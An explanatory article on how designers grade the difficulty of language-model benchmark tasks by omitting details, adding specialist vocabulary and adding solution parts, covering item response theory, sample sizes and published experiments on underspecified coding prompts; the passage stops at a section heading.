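# Grading the difficulty of language-model benchmark tasks by missing details, specialist vocabulary and number of parts

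## What a difficulty grade is and three ways to make a task harder

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's output. Designers often sort the tasks into grades of difficulty, such as easy, medium and hard, or level 1 to level 5. They usually base the grades on features of the tasks, before any model has tried them. Three common ways to raise a task's grade are to leave details out of the request, replace plain words with specialist ones, and ask for a solution with more parts. Experiments are needed to establish whether grades built this way put tasks in the right order and help to tell strong models from weak ones.

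### An item, its score and its grade

An item is one benchmark task with its written request (the prompt) and its scoring rule. Here is an invented one:

> A metal rod, 0.5 m long, starts at 100 °C throughout, with its ends held at 0 °C and its sides insulated. Its thermal diffusivity is 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ m²/s. Simulate the cooling and report the temperature at the midpoint after 300 seconds.

The relevant material property is thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast temperature differences even out. After the first couple of minutes, the midpoint temperature is very nearly (4/π) × 100 × exp(−π²αt/L²), where α is the diffusivity, t the time and L the length. With the numbers above, this is 34.2 °C. A short program that returns this value can serve as the reference solution, which is known to be correct and which a scorer compares outputs against. The scoring rule might accept any answer within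 half a degree.

Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so one attempt at an item is weak evidence of its difficulty. The pass rate is the share of attempts that satisfy the scoring rule. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, collect 50 answers to each prompt and use the pass rate as its difficulty score. A higher rate means the item is easier for the model tested.

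Measured difficulty is estimated from how often a set of models fails an item. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, treat the average error rate across a set of models as an item's true difficulty, and judge difficulty labels by how well they agree with it. Suppose four models pass the rod item in 10, 9, 6 and 1 of ten attempts. The average failure rate is 0.35. Without the weakest model, it falls to about 0.17, although the item is unchanged. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make a related objection, that the raw failure rate reflects how many models fail but not how capable those models are.

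Designed difficulty is the difficulty a designer predicts from an item's features before running any model, and a grade is the level the designer assigns based on that prediction. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (2025) grades items simply by the length of the reference solution, with under 30 lines as level 1 and 120 lines or more as level 5. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate method with 18 rubrics. Each rubric rates an item from 0 to "5 or above" on one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and the ratings do not depend on which models exist.

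Terms vary between papers. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the corresponding pair "nominal" and "empirical" difficulty. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts difficulty relative to a particular group of test-takers with difficulty on a scale fixed by a rubric.

### Why designers want grades

An average score doesn't show which tasks a model fails. A model that passes 70 of 100 simulation tasks may solve every simple cooling problem and nothing harder, or it may fail some tasks at every level of difficulty. Difficulty grades distinguish these two cases and show the level at which a model starts to fail.

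Grades also help compare models near their limits. Sun and colleagues describe two models that do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones. On a benchmark of mostly easy questions, the two score nearly the same because nearly every model succeeds on the easy grade (a ceiling). A well-chosen hard grade would separate them, as long as it isn't so hard that nearly every model fails (a floor). Sun and colleagues also describe a developer tracking one model during training. If the model improves only at difficulties the benchmark doesn't cover, its score may barely move.

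As models improve, their scores crowd together near the top of a benchmark, which then no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls this saturation. Yuan and colleagues therefore say that a benchmark's difficulty labels should be correct, so that it can be divided into subsets for models of different strength, and that its hardest subset should still be difficult for advanced models. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) describes a way to keep updating that subset. The user supplies a task template, such as tracking objects on a grid, and a model adjusts settings such as the grid size and the number of moves until a chosen target model scores close to a chosen value. Difficulty then depends on the target model's results, so the method gives up some of the independence that makes a designed grade attractive.

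### Leaving details out

Underspecification means that a prompt leaves out information that the scored solution depends on. If the rod prompt omits the diffusivity but says "a copper rod" instead of "a metal rod", anyone with a handbook can look up the value. Such an omission is recoverable, because convention, domain knowledge or the files at hand can settle the missing detail.

Removing a recoverable value can still make a competent answer fail. Reference values for copper differ slightly, and a solver who uses 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ gets 32.2 °C, which is two degrees below the reference answer and outside the half-degree tolerance. A designer who removes the value must therefore also widen the tolerance, or the item will test which handbook the solver used.

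If the task gives the diffusivity again but leaves out "after 300 seconds", the solver doesn't know which time to use. The midpoint is at about 94 °C after one minute and about 9 °C after ten, and there is no physical reason to choose 300 seconds over either. This is an unrecoverable omission because only the person who set the task can supply the detail, so a solver who cannot ask can pass only by luck.

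Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, built grades on almost exactly this line. Their tasks ask a model to write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates rock and fluids underground, and they sort every value in a task into one of four tiers:

- software defaults, such as the output format
- standard numerical settings, such as a solver's tolerance
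- values a specialist could infer, such as densities and viscosities
- values that define the problem, such as geometry, applied loads and the duration of the simulation

The medium grade leaves out the defaults and numerical settings. The hard grade also leaves out material values that can be inferred. Every grade keeps the values that define the problem, so the copper rod task can omit the diffusivity at the hard grade but can never omit the duration.

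Other designers want cases where the solver cannot recover the missing detail, to see whether a model asks for help. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) score each removable piece of a prompt 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and on guessability (whether a solver could infer it). A piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The rod's duration would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while copper's diffusivity, which is critical but easy to look up, would score 0. They also warn that removing the wrong piece turns the prompt into a different, valid task. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, a solver who returns all users has done what the prompt asks but is marked wrong against the original reference answer.

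People disagree about whether a task with a missing detail is hard or just faulty. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), for example, criticizes benchmark writers who start with a prompt that works and delete words until models fail.

### What omission is not

People often use the same name for other defects. A request is ambiguous when its words have several distinct readings. If the rod's ends are at "0 degrees", for example, that could mean Celsius or Fahrenheit. A request is contradictory when its statements cannot all be true, as with a rod 0.5 m long whose midpoint is 40 cm from each end. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes both from incompleteness and rewrites one programming task in all three ways. The original task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version drops "triangular", the contradictory version mixes a request for code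 with a request for a textual formula, and the ambiguous version describes a three-sided form stretched across a distance.

A vague term has one meaning but no precise boundary, such as "a long time" in "Simulate the rod for a long time". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) contrasts "harmful", which is ambiguous because it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, with "tall", which is vague because it refers to one property but no particular height.

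These distinctions matter because a solver can fill a recoverable gap from a handbook but can't resolve a contradiction that way. In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) introduce two of the defects separately. For what they call under-specification, they delete exactly one explicit constraint, such as "in ascending order" from a request to sort a matrix. For lexical vagueness, they substitute broader words ("arrange" for "sort") but keep every constraint. They leave the reference solutions and tests unchanged, so any change in the pass rate comes from the wording.

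Papers define these terms differently, so two studies of "underspecified prompts" may involve quite different changes to the prompts. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses "underspecification" as an umbrella term that includes ambiguous and contradictory prompts. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) uses "vagueness ambiguity" for what is mostly omission, as in a request for the product of a number's digits that does not specify whether to include all the digits or only the odd ones. Pu and colleagues define underspecification more narrowly, as missing information without which nobody can complete the request.

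### Specialist words

The second way to raise the grade is to replace plain wording with specialist vocabulary, such as changing "its ends held at 0 °C" to "Dirichlet boundaries at 0 °C". In differential equations, a Dirichlet boundary is one where the problem fixes the value of the unknown quantity, here the temperature. A solver who knows the term has the same information as before, but one who confuses it with a Neumann boundary, where the problem fixes the heat flow, might treat the ends as insulated and conclude that the rod stays at 100 °C forever.

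Jargon mapping means turning specialist or abstract wording into the concrete functions, parameters or values a solution needs. Ho and colleagues give a less typical example from GEOS, which has components named DruckerPrager, ExtendedDruckerPrager, DruckerPragerHardening and ViscoDruckerPrager. The input file must contain the right one. Jargon of this kind is the opposite of lexical vagueness, because the specialist term is usually more precise than ordinary wording.

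A designer can easily change two things at once here. Replacing a stated end temperature with "Dirichlet boundaries" adds jargon and also removes the number, because the term gives only the type of boundary condition. If the pass rate then falls, nobody can tell which change caused it.

### More parts

Compositional complexity is how many components a solution must combine and how they depend on one another. The original rod item needs only a routine that advances the temperature in time and a line that reads off the midpoint temperature. If the task adds a heater at the midpoint that switches on at 60 seconds and off at 120, the routine also needs a heat source that varies with time. A further version withholds the heater's power and supplies a file of temperature readings from an earlier run, with an instruction to fit the power to the readings. The solver must then write a simulation that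 includes the heater, run it repeatedly inside a fitting routine, and use the fitted power in a final run. An error in the heater code makes the fitted power wrong, which makes the final answer wrong too.

Most grading schemes count parts in some way. In *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations, easy items typically have one or two tags for physical laws and hard items have three or more, though the grade also depends on other criteria. *ARGUS* (2026) scores a customer-service task by adding the number of conditional behaviours in the customer's goal to the number of actions that alter the database, then divides the range of scores into four grades of similar size.

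Counting a task's parts does not show whether they depend on each other. A task with ten unrelated rods, each as simple as the original, also has many parts, and a solver who gets each one right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are correct. Failures rise because there are more chances to make an error, while the level of quantitative reasoning required stays the same.

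### Eight versions and no single ladder

The three changes can appear in any combination. The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, in *AgentOmnia* (2026), writes the difficulty of a task as a list of yes-or-no factors that the designer switches on, eight of them in that scheme. With three switches the rod item has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions:

| Diffusivity | Ends | Work required | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
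| stated | plain words | cooling only | 0 |
| omitted, copper named | plain words | cooling only | 1 |
| stated | specialist term | cooling only | 1 |
| stated | plain words | heater and fit | 1 |
| omitted, copper named | specialist term | cooling only | 2 |
| omitted, copper named | plain words | heater and fit | 2 |
| stated | specialist term | heater and fit | 2 |
| omitted, copper named | specialist term | heater and fit | 3 |

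If no change makes the task easier, a version is at least as hard as another when it has all of the other's changes and at least one more. This rule orders 19 of the 28 possible pairs and leaves nine unordered. One unordered pair consists of a vague simple task, in which the copper rod only cools and its diffusivity is not given, and an explicit complex task, which states every detail but adds a heater and a fit. A solver who knows metals but has never written a fitting routine will find the explicit task harder, while a solver with good numerical code but no data on copper will find the vague one harder.

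Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order because only some pairs can be ranked. A single scale of grades must rank or tie every pair, and the eight versions can be ranked without ties in 48 ways that fit the partial order. One popular solution is to count changes, as in the last column. This grades the cooling-only version with an omission and a specialist term as harder than the explicit version with a heater and a fit. That seems doubtful, because the first takes a physicist a minute with a handbook and the second could take an afternoon.

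Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the dimensions separate. In their illustration, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is 2 and the item requires 4. Its surplus in the third ability does not make up for this.

Even the 19 ranked pairs rest on an assumption that needs testing. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, state it formally for detail alone. They order the prompts for one programming task from least to most detailed, hold the hidden tests fixed, and ask whether the expected pass rate ever falls as detail increases. The assumption could also fail for added parts. For example, no one can solve the rod task without its duration except by luck. A version that adds the heater and the fitting step may be easier to pass if the file of readings happens to stop at exactly 300 seconds, because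 the solver then has a good guess at the missing duration.

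## How to tell whether grades separate models

Grades can order tasks by difficulty without separating models. They order tasks if average success falls as the grade rises, and they separate models if, at some grade, the differences between models exceed measurement error. For example, if every model passes 99% of the easy items and 1% of the hard ones, the grades order the tasks perfectly but don't show which model is better.

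Some difficulty labels do not even rank tasks correctly by difficulty. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write language-understanding questions at ten levels of difficulty, the rank correlation between requested and actual difficulty was only 0.021. They also judge a benchmark's hardest subset by its average error rate, treating a higher rate as better. A subset that every model failed completely would get the best possible score on that measure, even though it would not separate the models.

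### The item response formula

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. Its two-parameter version gives the chance that a language model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

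Take three grades with difficulties of −4, 1 and 6, and two models with abilities 0 and 2:

| Difficulty b | Model with t = 0 | Model with t = 2 | Average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50% | 46.2 points |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1% | 1.6 points |

The average score falls from 99% to 50% to 1%, so the grades order the tasks correctly. But the two models differ by only about 1.5 points at the easy and hard grades, compared with 46 points at the middle grade, because scores near the maximum or minimum leave little room for a difference. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) gives this problem as a reason to predict an item's difficulty before using it.

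Floor and ceiling effects depend on which models take the test. Two models with abilities 5 and 7 would differ by 46 points at the hard grade and by almost nothing at the other two. So a grade that doesn't separate current models can still be worth keeping for later ones.

An item's discrimination, a, matters as much as its difficulty, b. At b = 1, the same two models differ by about 12 points if a = 0.25 and by about 90 points if a = 3. At a = 0 the item is uninformative, as *BRIDGE* (2026) points out, because ability has no effect on the chance of success. The rod task without its duration comes close to this. A strong model is hardly more likely than a weak one to guess 300 seconds, so both usually fail and the item looks hard. A top grade full of such items would be correctly ranked as the hardest, but it would barely separate strong models from weak ones.

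Differences in discrimination can also change which of two items is harder. Suppose one item has discrimination a = 0.5 and difficulty b = 0, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5. A model with ability −2 passes the first 27% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. A model with ability 2 passes the first 73% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The second item is harder for the weak model and easier for the strong one, so no single grading orders the items correctly for both.

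This cannot happen if all items share one discrimination, as in the one-parameter version, the Rasch model. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, tried versions with one to four parameters and found that one-parameter versions, with or without an allowance for guessing, worked best on their datasets. However, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, cites two earlier studies in which item response theory did not work well on language models, and suggests that randomness in the models' answers is part of the reason.

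### Writing difficulty as a sum of design features

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty, b, from results but does not explain why the item is hard. In 1973 Gerhard Fischer proposed an extension that does, the linear logistic test model. It keeps the Rasch formula, but each item's difficulty is a weighted sum of features the designer lists in advance. *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) describes Fischer's first application, a calculus test with 29 items and eight operations, such as the product rule and differentiating sin x. Six of the eight operations contributed significantly to difficulty. Difficulties calculated from the eight weights correlated at 0.87 with those estimated separately for each item.

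For the three sources of difficulty in a benchmark, the sum would be

b = c + w₁O + w₂J + w₃C

where O is 1 if the prompt omits a detail, J is 1 if it uses specialist terms, C is 1 if the solution needs more parts, and each is otherwise 0. The constant c is the difficulty of the plain version. The eight versions of the rod task supply every combination of O, J and C. A researcher would run many language models on all eight, and would do the same for many other base tasks, each with its own constant.

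If w₂ is near zero, specialist terms do not make these tasks harder, and a scheme that raises the grade for them is wrong. If w₃ is 3 while w₁ and w₂ are 0.5 each, one added heater adds more difficulty than an omission and a specialist term combined. Grading by the number of changes treats all three weights as equal.

To test whether the weighted sum is adequate, the researcher also fits the Rasch model with a free difficulty for every version and compares the two fits. For the eight versions of one task, the Rasch model has seven free difficulties, because one only sets the zero of the scale, and the weighted sum has three weights. If twice the gain in log-likelihood from the four extra parameters exceeds 9.49, the sum fails at the 5% level. It often fails. In Baghaei and Kubinger's example, a reading test with 12 items and four operations, twice the gain was 1,108, against a threshold of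 14. But large samples make this comparison very strict, and Baghaei and Kubinger repeat Fischer's advice not to overrate it. Whether the weights stay stable across items and populations matters more.

Three practical lessons from school tests apply to benchmarks. The first is that nobody can estimate a feature's effect on difficulty if every item has it, or separate the effects of features that always occur together. If every task in the hard grade omits a detail, uses specialist terms and has extra parts, the results cannot show which of these made the tasks harder.

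Features unrelated to the skill being tested can also affect difficulty. In Kubinger's analysis of a university statistics exam, the statistical operations adequately explained the items' difficulties only when combined with each item's position in the booklet and the length of its text. Leaving out details shortens a prompt and adding parts lengthens it, so the analysis should also account for prompt length.

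When Fischer weighted each calculus rule by the number of times an item used it, some rules had negative estimated difficulties, as if needing them made an item easier. Recording only whether an item used each rule removed the negative values. Kubinger later used the counts and got a good fit with positive difficulties. So even in differential calculus, it was unclear whether using the same component a second time makes a task harder, but benchmark designers who count parts assume it does.

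### Why the sum needs an interaction term

A plain sum assumes that an omission adds the same difficulty to a simple task as to a complex one. But in the version of the rod task with a heater, the solver has a file of temperature readings. A solver who doesn't know copper's diffusivity can fit it from how fast the rod cools, along with the heater's power. The omission therefore might add 1.5 to the difficulty of the simple task and only 0.5 to that of the complex one. In other tasks, an omission could add more difficulty to the complex version, because a wrong guess spoils every later part that uses it.

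An additive fit to these numbers would give the omission a weight of about 1.0, which is wrong for both tasks. The remedy is to add a product:

b = c + w₁O + w₂J + w₃C + w₁₃(O × C)

Here w₁₃ is −1.0, the change in the effect of an omission when the task also has more parts. Similar product terms cover the other two pairs of changes and all three changes together. Estimating these terms requires a crossed design. Suppose a benchmark instead adds its changes cumulatively, with an omission at grade 2, specialist vocabulary at grade 3 and extra parts at grade 4. Such a benchmark never tests extra parts on a fully specified prompt.

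Pass rates can suggest an interaction even when the effects on b simply add. Suppose a model of ability 0 faces a simple task with b = −3, an omission always adds 1.5 to b, and extra parts always add 2. The omission then lowers the pass rate by about 13.5 points on the simple task (from 95% to 82%) and by 35 points on the complex one (from 73% to 38%). This happens because the curve relating difficulty to pass rate flattens near 100%, so the same added difficulty costs fewer points there. A paper that reports "omissions hurt more on complex tasks" from percentages alone may have found only this effect. Multiplying success rates over components gives another baseline, so a paper that claims an interaction should state which baseline the results depart from.

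The weight of each feature can also differ between solvers. The linear logistic test model assumes that everyone solves an item by the same operations, which Baghaei and Kubinger list among its limitations. For language models, the natural check is to add an interaction term between each feature and the model or model family, which would show whether, for example, specialist terms lower one family's scores much more than another's.

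### Features that should change difficulty and features that should not

Psychometricians divide the features of an item into radicals, which should change its difficulty, and incidentals, which should not. *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, by Gierl, Zhou and Alves, explains that test writers change only incidentals to produce equivalent items, and change at least one radical to produce items of different difficulty. In the rod task, the heater is a radical. Asking for the temperature after 320 seconds instead of 300 changes an incidental.

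Specialist wording is harder to classify. If a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work with engineers, the skill includes knowing what a Dirichlet boundary is, so the wording is a radical. The same wording is an obstacle unrelated to the skill if the benchmark is meant to measure numerical programming. The designer has to decide beforehand which skill the benchmark measures, because a fall in the pass rate looks the same in both cases.

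Designers have a mixed record of guessing which features of a question are incidentals, meaning features that don't affect difficulty. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analysed over 300 question generators from four university science and engineering classes and found that in most cases the choice of parameters did not significantly affect difficulty. Changing a problem's context seems riskier. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, built 612 picture-based maths items from 48 templates and used data from 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg. They expected the pictured context to be an incidental, but among the templates on numbers it significantly changed difficulty in six of seven for the first school year, seven of eight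 for the third and two of eight for the fifth.

Some radicals, the features meant to change a task's difficulty, lost their effect as pupils got older. Having to carry a digit made addition harder in the third school year but had no significant effect in the fifth, probably because the older pupils had practised it so much. Similarly, a feature that makes a task hard for one generation of language models could have no effect on the next. Designers need to re-estimate the features' weights as models improve. They also need control rewrites that change only incidentals, the features assumed not to affect difficulty.

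### How many items a grade needs

Splitting a benchmark into grades leaves fewer items in each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate p on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n). With 150 items, two models that each pass about half must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, if the comparison uses only their pass rates. Within a grade of 30 items, they must differ by about 25 points.

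In the earlier example, the middle grade's expected difference of 46 points is well above the threshold. By the same formula, the hard grade would need roughly 320 items for its expected difference of 1.5 points to reach the threshold.

The standard-error formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near zero. A model that passes 0 of 30 items gets a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to fail every item. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on this formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, finds that bootstrap intervals (from resampling the data) also perform poorly, and recommends other methods. For zero successes, an exact bound is simple to calculate. If the true pass rate is p, the chance of failing all 30 items is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 9.5%. Zero successes in 30 therefore still allow a true rate of up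 to about 9.5% (a one-sided 95% bound), so two models that both score zero could have true rates of 0.1% and 9%. By symmetry, a perfect score on 30 items allows a true rate as low as about 90.5%. Lowering the upper bound for a zero score to 1% takes 299 items.

Some designers of benchmarks for AI agents accept small task sets because the tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. Wang acknowledges that a single success on such a task can be very informative, but adds that failure is the expected result and provides no information.

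Repeated attempts help, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues found that single-attempt runs of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 school maths problems differed by as much as 18.6 points between the best run and the worst. They split the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Here μ is the mean pass rate, σ is the spread of pass rates between items, n is the number of items and k is the number of attempts per item. More attempts shrink only the first part. The rest comes from the choice of items, and only more items can reduce it. For a grade of 30 items with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per item, 4.5 with ten, and 3.7 with unlimited attempts.

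### Rewrites of the same item

To measure how much harder a missing detail makes a task, a designer can compare 30 fully specified tasks with 30 different tasks that each lack a detail, or write both versions of the same 30 tasks.

Suppose pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, and omitting a detail lowers them by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks. Suppose also that there are enough attempts to average out the randomness in the answers. With separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 7.7 points, so a 15-point drop falls just short of the 5% significance threshold. With rewrites of the same tasks, each task's own difficulty cancels out and only the variation in the drop remains. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, and a 4-point drop would be detectable.

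The algebra is the same as for two models that answer the same questions. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is large when the same tasks are hard for both sides. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate problems and one attempt each, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart. Using the same problems lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. A graded benchmark can use both kinds of pairing by having every model attempt every version of every task.

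Rewrites also remove a bias that adding more items would not. If the fully specified tasks happen to be about rods and the underspecified ones about turbulent flow, the difference in pass rates partly reflects the difference in difficulty between the subjects.

Results on different versions of the same task are correlated, which makes comparisons between versions more precise but an overall average less certain. Writing 30 tasks in eight versions each produces 240 prompts, but the sample still contains only 30 tasks. Miller gives a similar example, a maths benchmark with 250 questions, each in several languages, for a total of 2,500 items. Treating the items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while treating each question as one cluster gave 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases similarly, by resampling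 whole questions.

In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) tested 16 or 17 language models per dataset on pairs of questions that differed in one feature. One edit, for example, added a fourth type of clothing to a shopping sum that had three. Edits meant to make questions harder lowered average accuracy by 15 points on school maths problems and 24 points on logic puzzles. Edits meant to make them easier raised it by 32 and 29 points. The three models that improved on the supposedly harder versions all had accuracy below 15% on the originals. Their accuracy could not fall much further and they may have been guessing, so even a well-made pair is weak evidence of which version is harder for a model that already scores near the minimum.

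### Tests for a graded benchmark

A graded benchmark should pass these tests:

- Average success falls from each grade to the next, for individual models away from the floor and ceiling as well as for the pool.
- At one grade or more, the models under comparison differ by more than the measurement error, with all versions of a task counted as one cluster.
- On hard items, models that are stronger overall succeed more often. If they don't, the items may lack information that nobody can recover.
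- Each source of difficulty lowers success in paired rewrites that change nothing else.
- Rewrites that alter only incidental features leave success unchanged within a margin fixed in advance.
- The order of the grades agrees with weights and interactions estimated from a crossed design.
- Every score of zero or 100% comes with the number of tasks and an exact bound.

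## Experiments that remove details from coding prompts

Coding tasks suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can rewrite the request without changing the hidden tests. Most of the experiments use HumanEval, whose short Python tasks have a brief description and usually an example or two. Removing details from these prompts generally lowers pass rates. On longer prompts the average effect is close to zero, and models pass some tasks that they failed with the full prompt.

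### Forty-one prompts for one problem

Zi and colleagues built PartialOrderEval, which turns each programming problem into 41 prompts with different amounts of detail. The procedure starts with the most detailed prompt and works down:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the original prompt and the reference solution, and describes step by step how the solution works.
2. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, tries the problem from this description and must pass at least 80% of the time. Zi and colleagues had to edit or regenerate 25 descriptions to reach this threshold.
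3. Another model, Qwen3-8B, condenses the description to at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 words.
4. A script keeps a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, with four draws at each level.
5. The script also blanks out a continuous block of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, in four different positions.
6. The least detailed prompt has no description, only the function's name, its arguments and any code that comes before it.

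This gives seven summaries, 32 prompts with missing paragraphs or sentences, and the two extremes. A 100-word summary counts as more detailed than a 50-word one, but the scheme does not rank a 50-word summary against a prompt that keeps 40% of the paragraphs.

Zi and colleagues tested eight models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used HumanEval and two 60-problem parts of ParEval, a benchmark of scientific code in C++. One part requires serial code and the other requires OpenMP code, which divides the work among several processor cores.

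More detail usually helped. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B passed 28% of the problems with no description, 80% with 50 words, 86% with 100 and 92% with 200. With the full description it passed 86%, ten fewer of the 164 problems than with 200 words. On the serial problems it passed 87% with 75 words, 90% with 150 and 98% with the full description. On the OpenMP problems it passed 48% with no description, 80% with 200 words and 97% with the full description. The Llama models showed similar trends. A function's name alone was often enough to infer the task.

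Larger models did better at every level of detail, and the gap between large and small models was wider on ParEval than on HumanEval. Zi and colleagues conclude that ParEval discriminates better between models. But the original prompts already show the same gaps:

| Prompt and model | HumanEval | ParEval, serial | ParEval, OpenMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, Qwen 14B | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
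| Original, Qwen 1.5B | 65.9% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Gap | 20.7 points | 28.3 points | 36.7 points |
| 80% of paragraphs, Qwen 14B | 74.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| 80% of paragraphs, Qwen 1.5B | 58.7% | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| Gap | 16.0 points | 29.6 points | 33.8 points |

On ParEval, the detailed prompts raised both models' scores by about 10 to 13 points. The gap between the models changed by only one to three points, which is well within the noise for 60 problems. In this comparison, adding detail made the problems easier but no better at separating the two models.

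Another problem is that the ladder removes hints about the algorithm as well as requirements, and the results cannot separate the effects of the two. For example, one ParEval problem supplies a function for the Fourier transform and asks for the inverse transform. That request is already complete, since the inverse transform is a standard operation. The full description adds a recipe: conjugate the numbers, apply the forward transform, conjugate again and divide by the number of values. Even the shortest summary keeps most of it: "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." The 14B model's near-perfect ParEval scores with the full description are also partly due to the study's design, because Zi and colleagues revised the descriptions until that model could use them.

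Randomly sampling paragraphs can also jumble the prompt. In the published prompts for the Fourier problem, the remaining paragraphs are out of order, and the heading about scaling the output is above text from a different step. A model that fails on such a prompt may have been misled by it. This could partly explain why Qwen 14B scored 75% on HumanEval when given 80% of the paragraphs, but 80% when given a 50-word summary.

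Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the idea in *TaskEval*, using GPT-4 to write each task at three levels of detail. The first level gives the inputs, the outputs and the general aim, the second adds a description of the reference code, and the third adds the code's variable names and helper functions. Each level had six phrasings, and each of five models attempted every phrasing five times, producing 90 programs per task. Tambon and colleagues pooled these 90 results into a single score before fitting an item response model, so they estimated the difficulty of each task but not the effect of each level of detail. The tasks that best separated stronger from weaker models had difficulties between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

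A single detail can matter a lot. In one example from Tambon and colleagues, a task asks for a function that writes a database query, and all five models passed when the prompt included a sample of the expected query. They removed such samples from their own prompts, and the task received a difficulty score of 0.75, among the harder ones.

### Deleting one constraint

Removing exactly one requirement comes closer to what a benchmark designer does. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, using HumanEval and 1,055 programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini wrote 3,651 rewrites of three types. Under-specification deletes a single requirement and lexical vagueness makes the wording vaguer, as described earlier. Syntax and formatting noise adds typos, broken brackets or damaged layout but removes no information.

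Ten models attempted every version once, with randomness in their answers switched off. They ranged from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The average changes in pass rate, in percentage points, were:

| Rewrite | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One constraint deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The last row is a control. On HumanEval, deleting a constraint lowered scores about eight times as much as adding a handful of typos, so the missing information clearly mattered. All ten models' scores fell, by 7.9 to 15.3 points.

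In percentage points, the strongest and weakest models lost similar amounts: 9.7 for GPT-5-mini and 7.9 for CodeLlama 7B. Their losses differed much more on the scale of the item response formula, with GPT-5-mini's odds of passing falling by a factor of four (from 96.3% to 86.6%) and CodeLlama's by a factor of 1.4 (from 37.2% to 29.3%). In that sense the deletions brought the two models closer together, which would happen if some of the deleted constraints were impossible to recover. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* reports a similar pattern. Its rewrites of coding tasks, some of which omit details, hurt the most advanced models most, and GPT-4's performance dropped by more than 30%. But a model that passes nearly every task also has more passes to lose.

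The average change on LiveCodeBench is small, but many individual results changed. When a constraint was deleted, 387 passes across the ten models became failures and 294 failures became passes, or 0.76 gains per loss. The study reports 0.89 because it averages the ratios of the individual models. On HumanEval there were 240 losses and only 47 gains.

### Why some failures became passes

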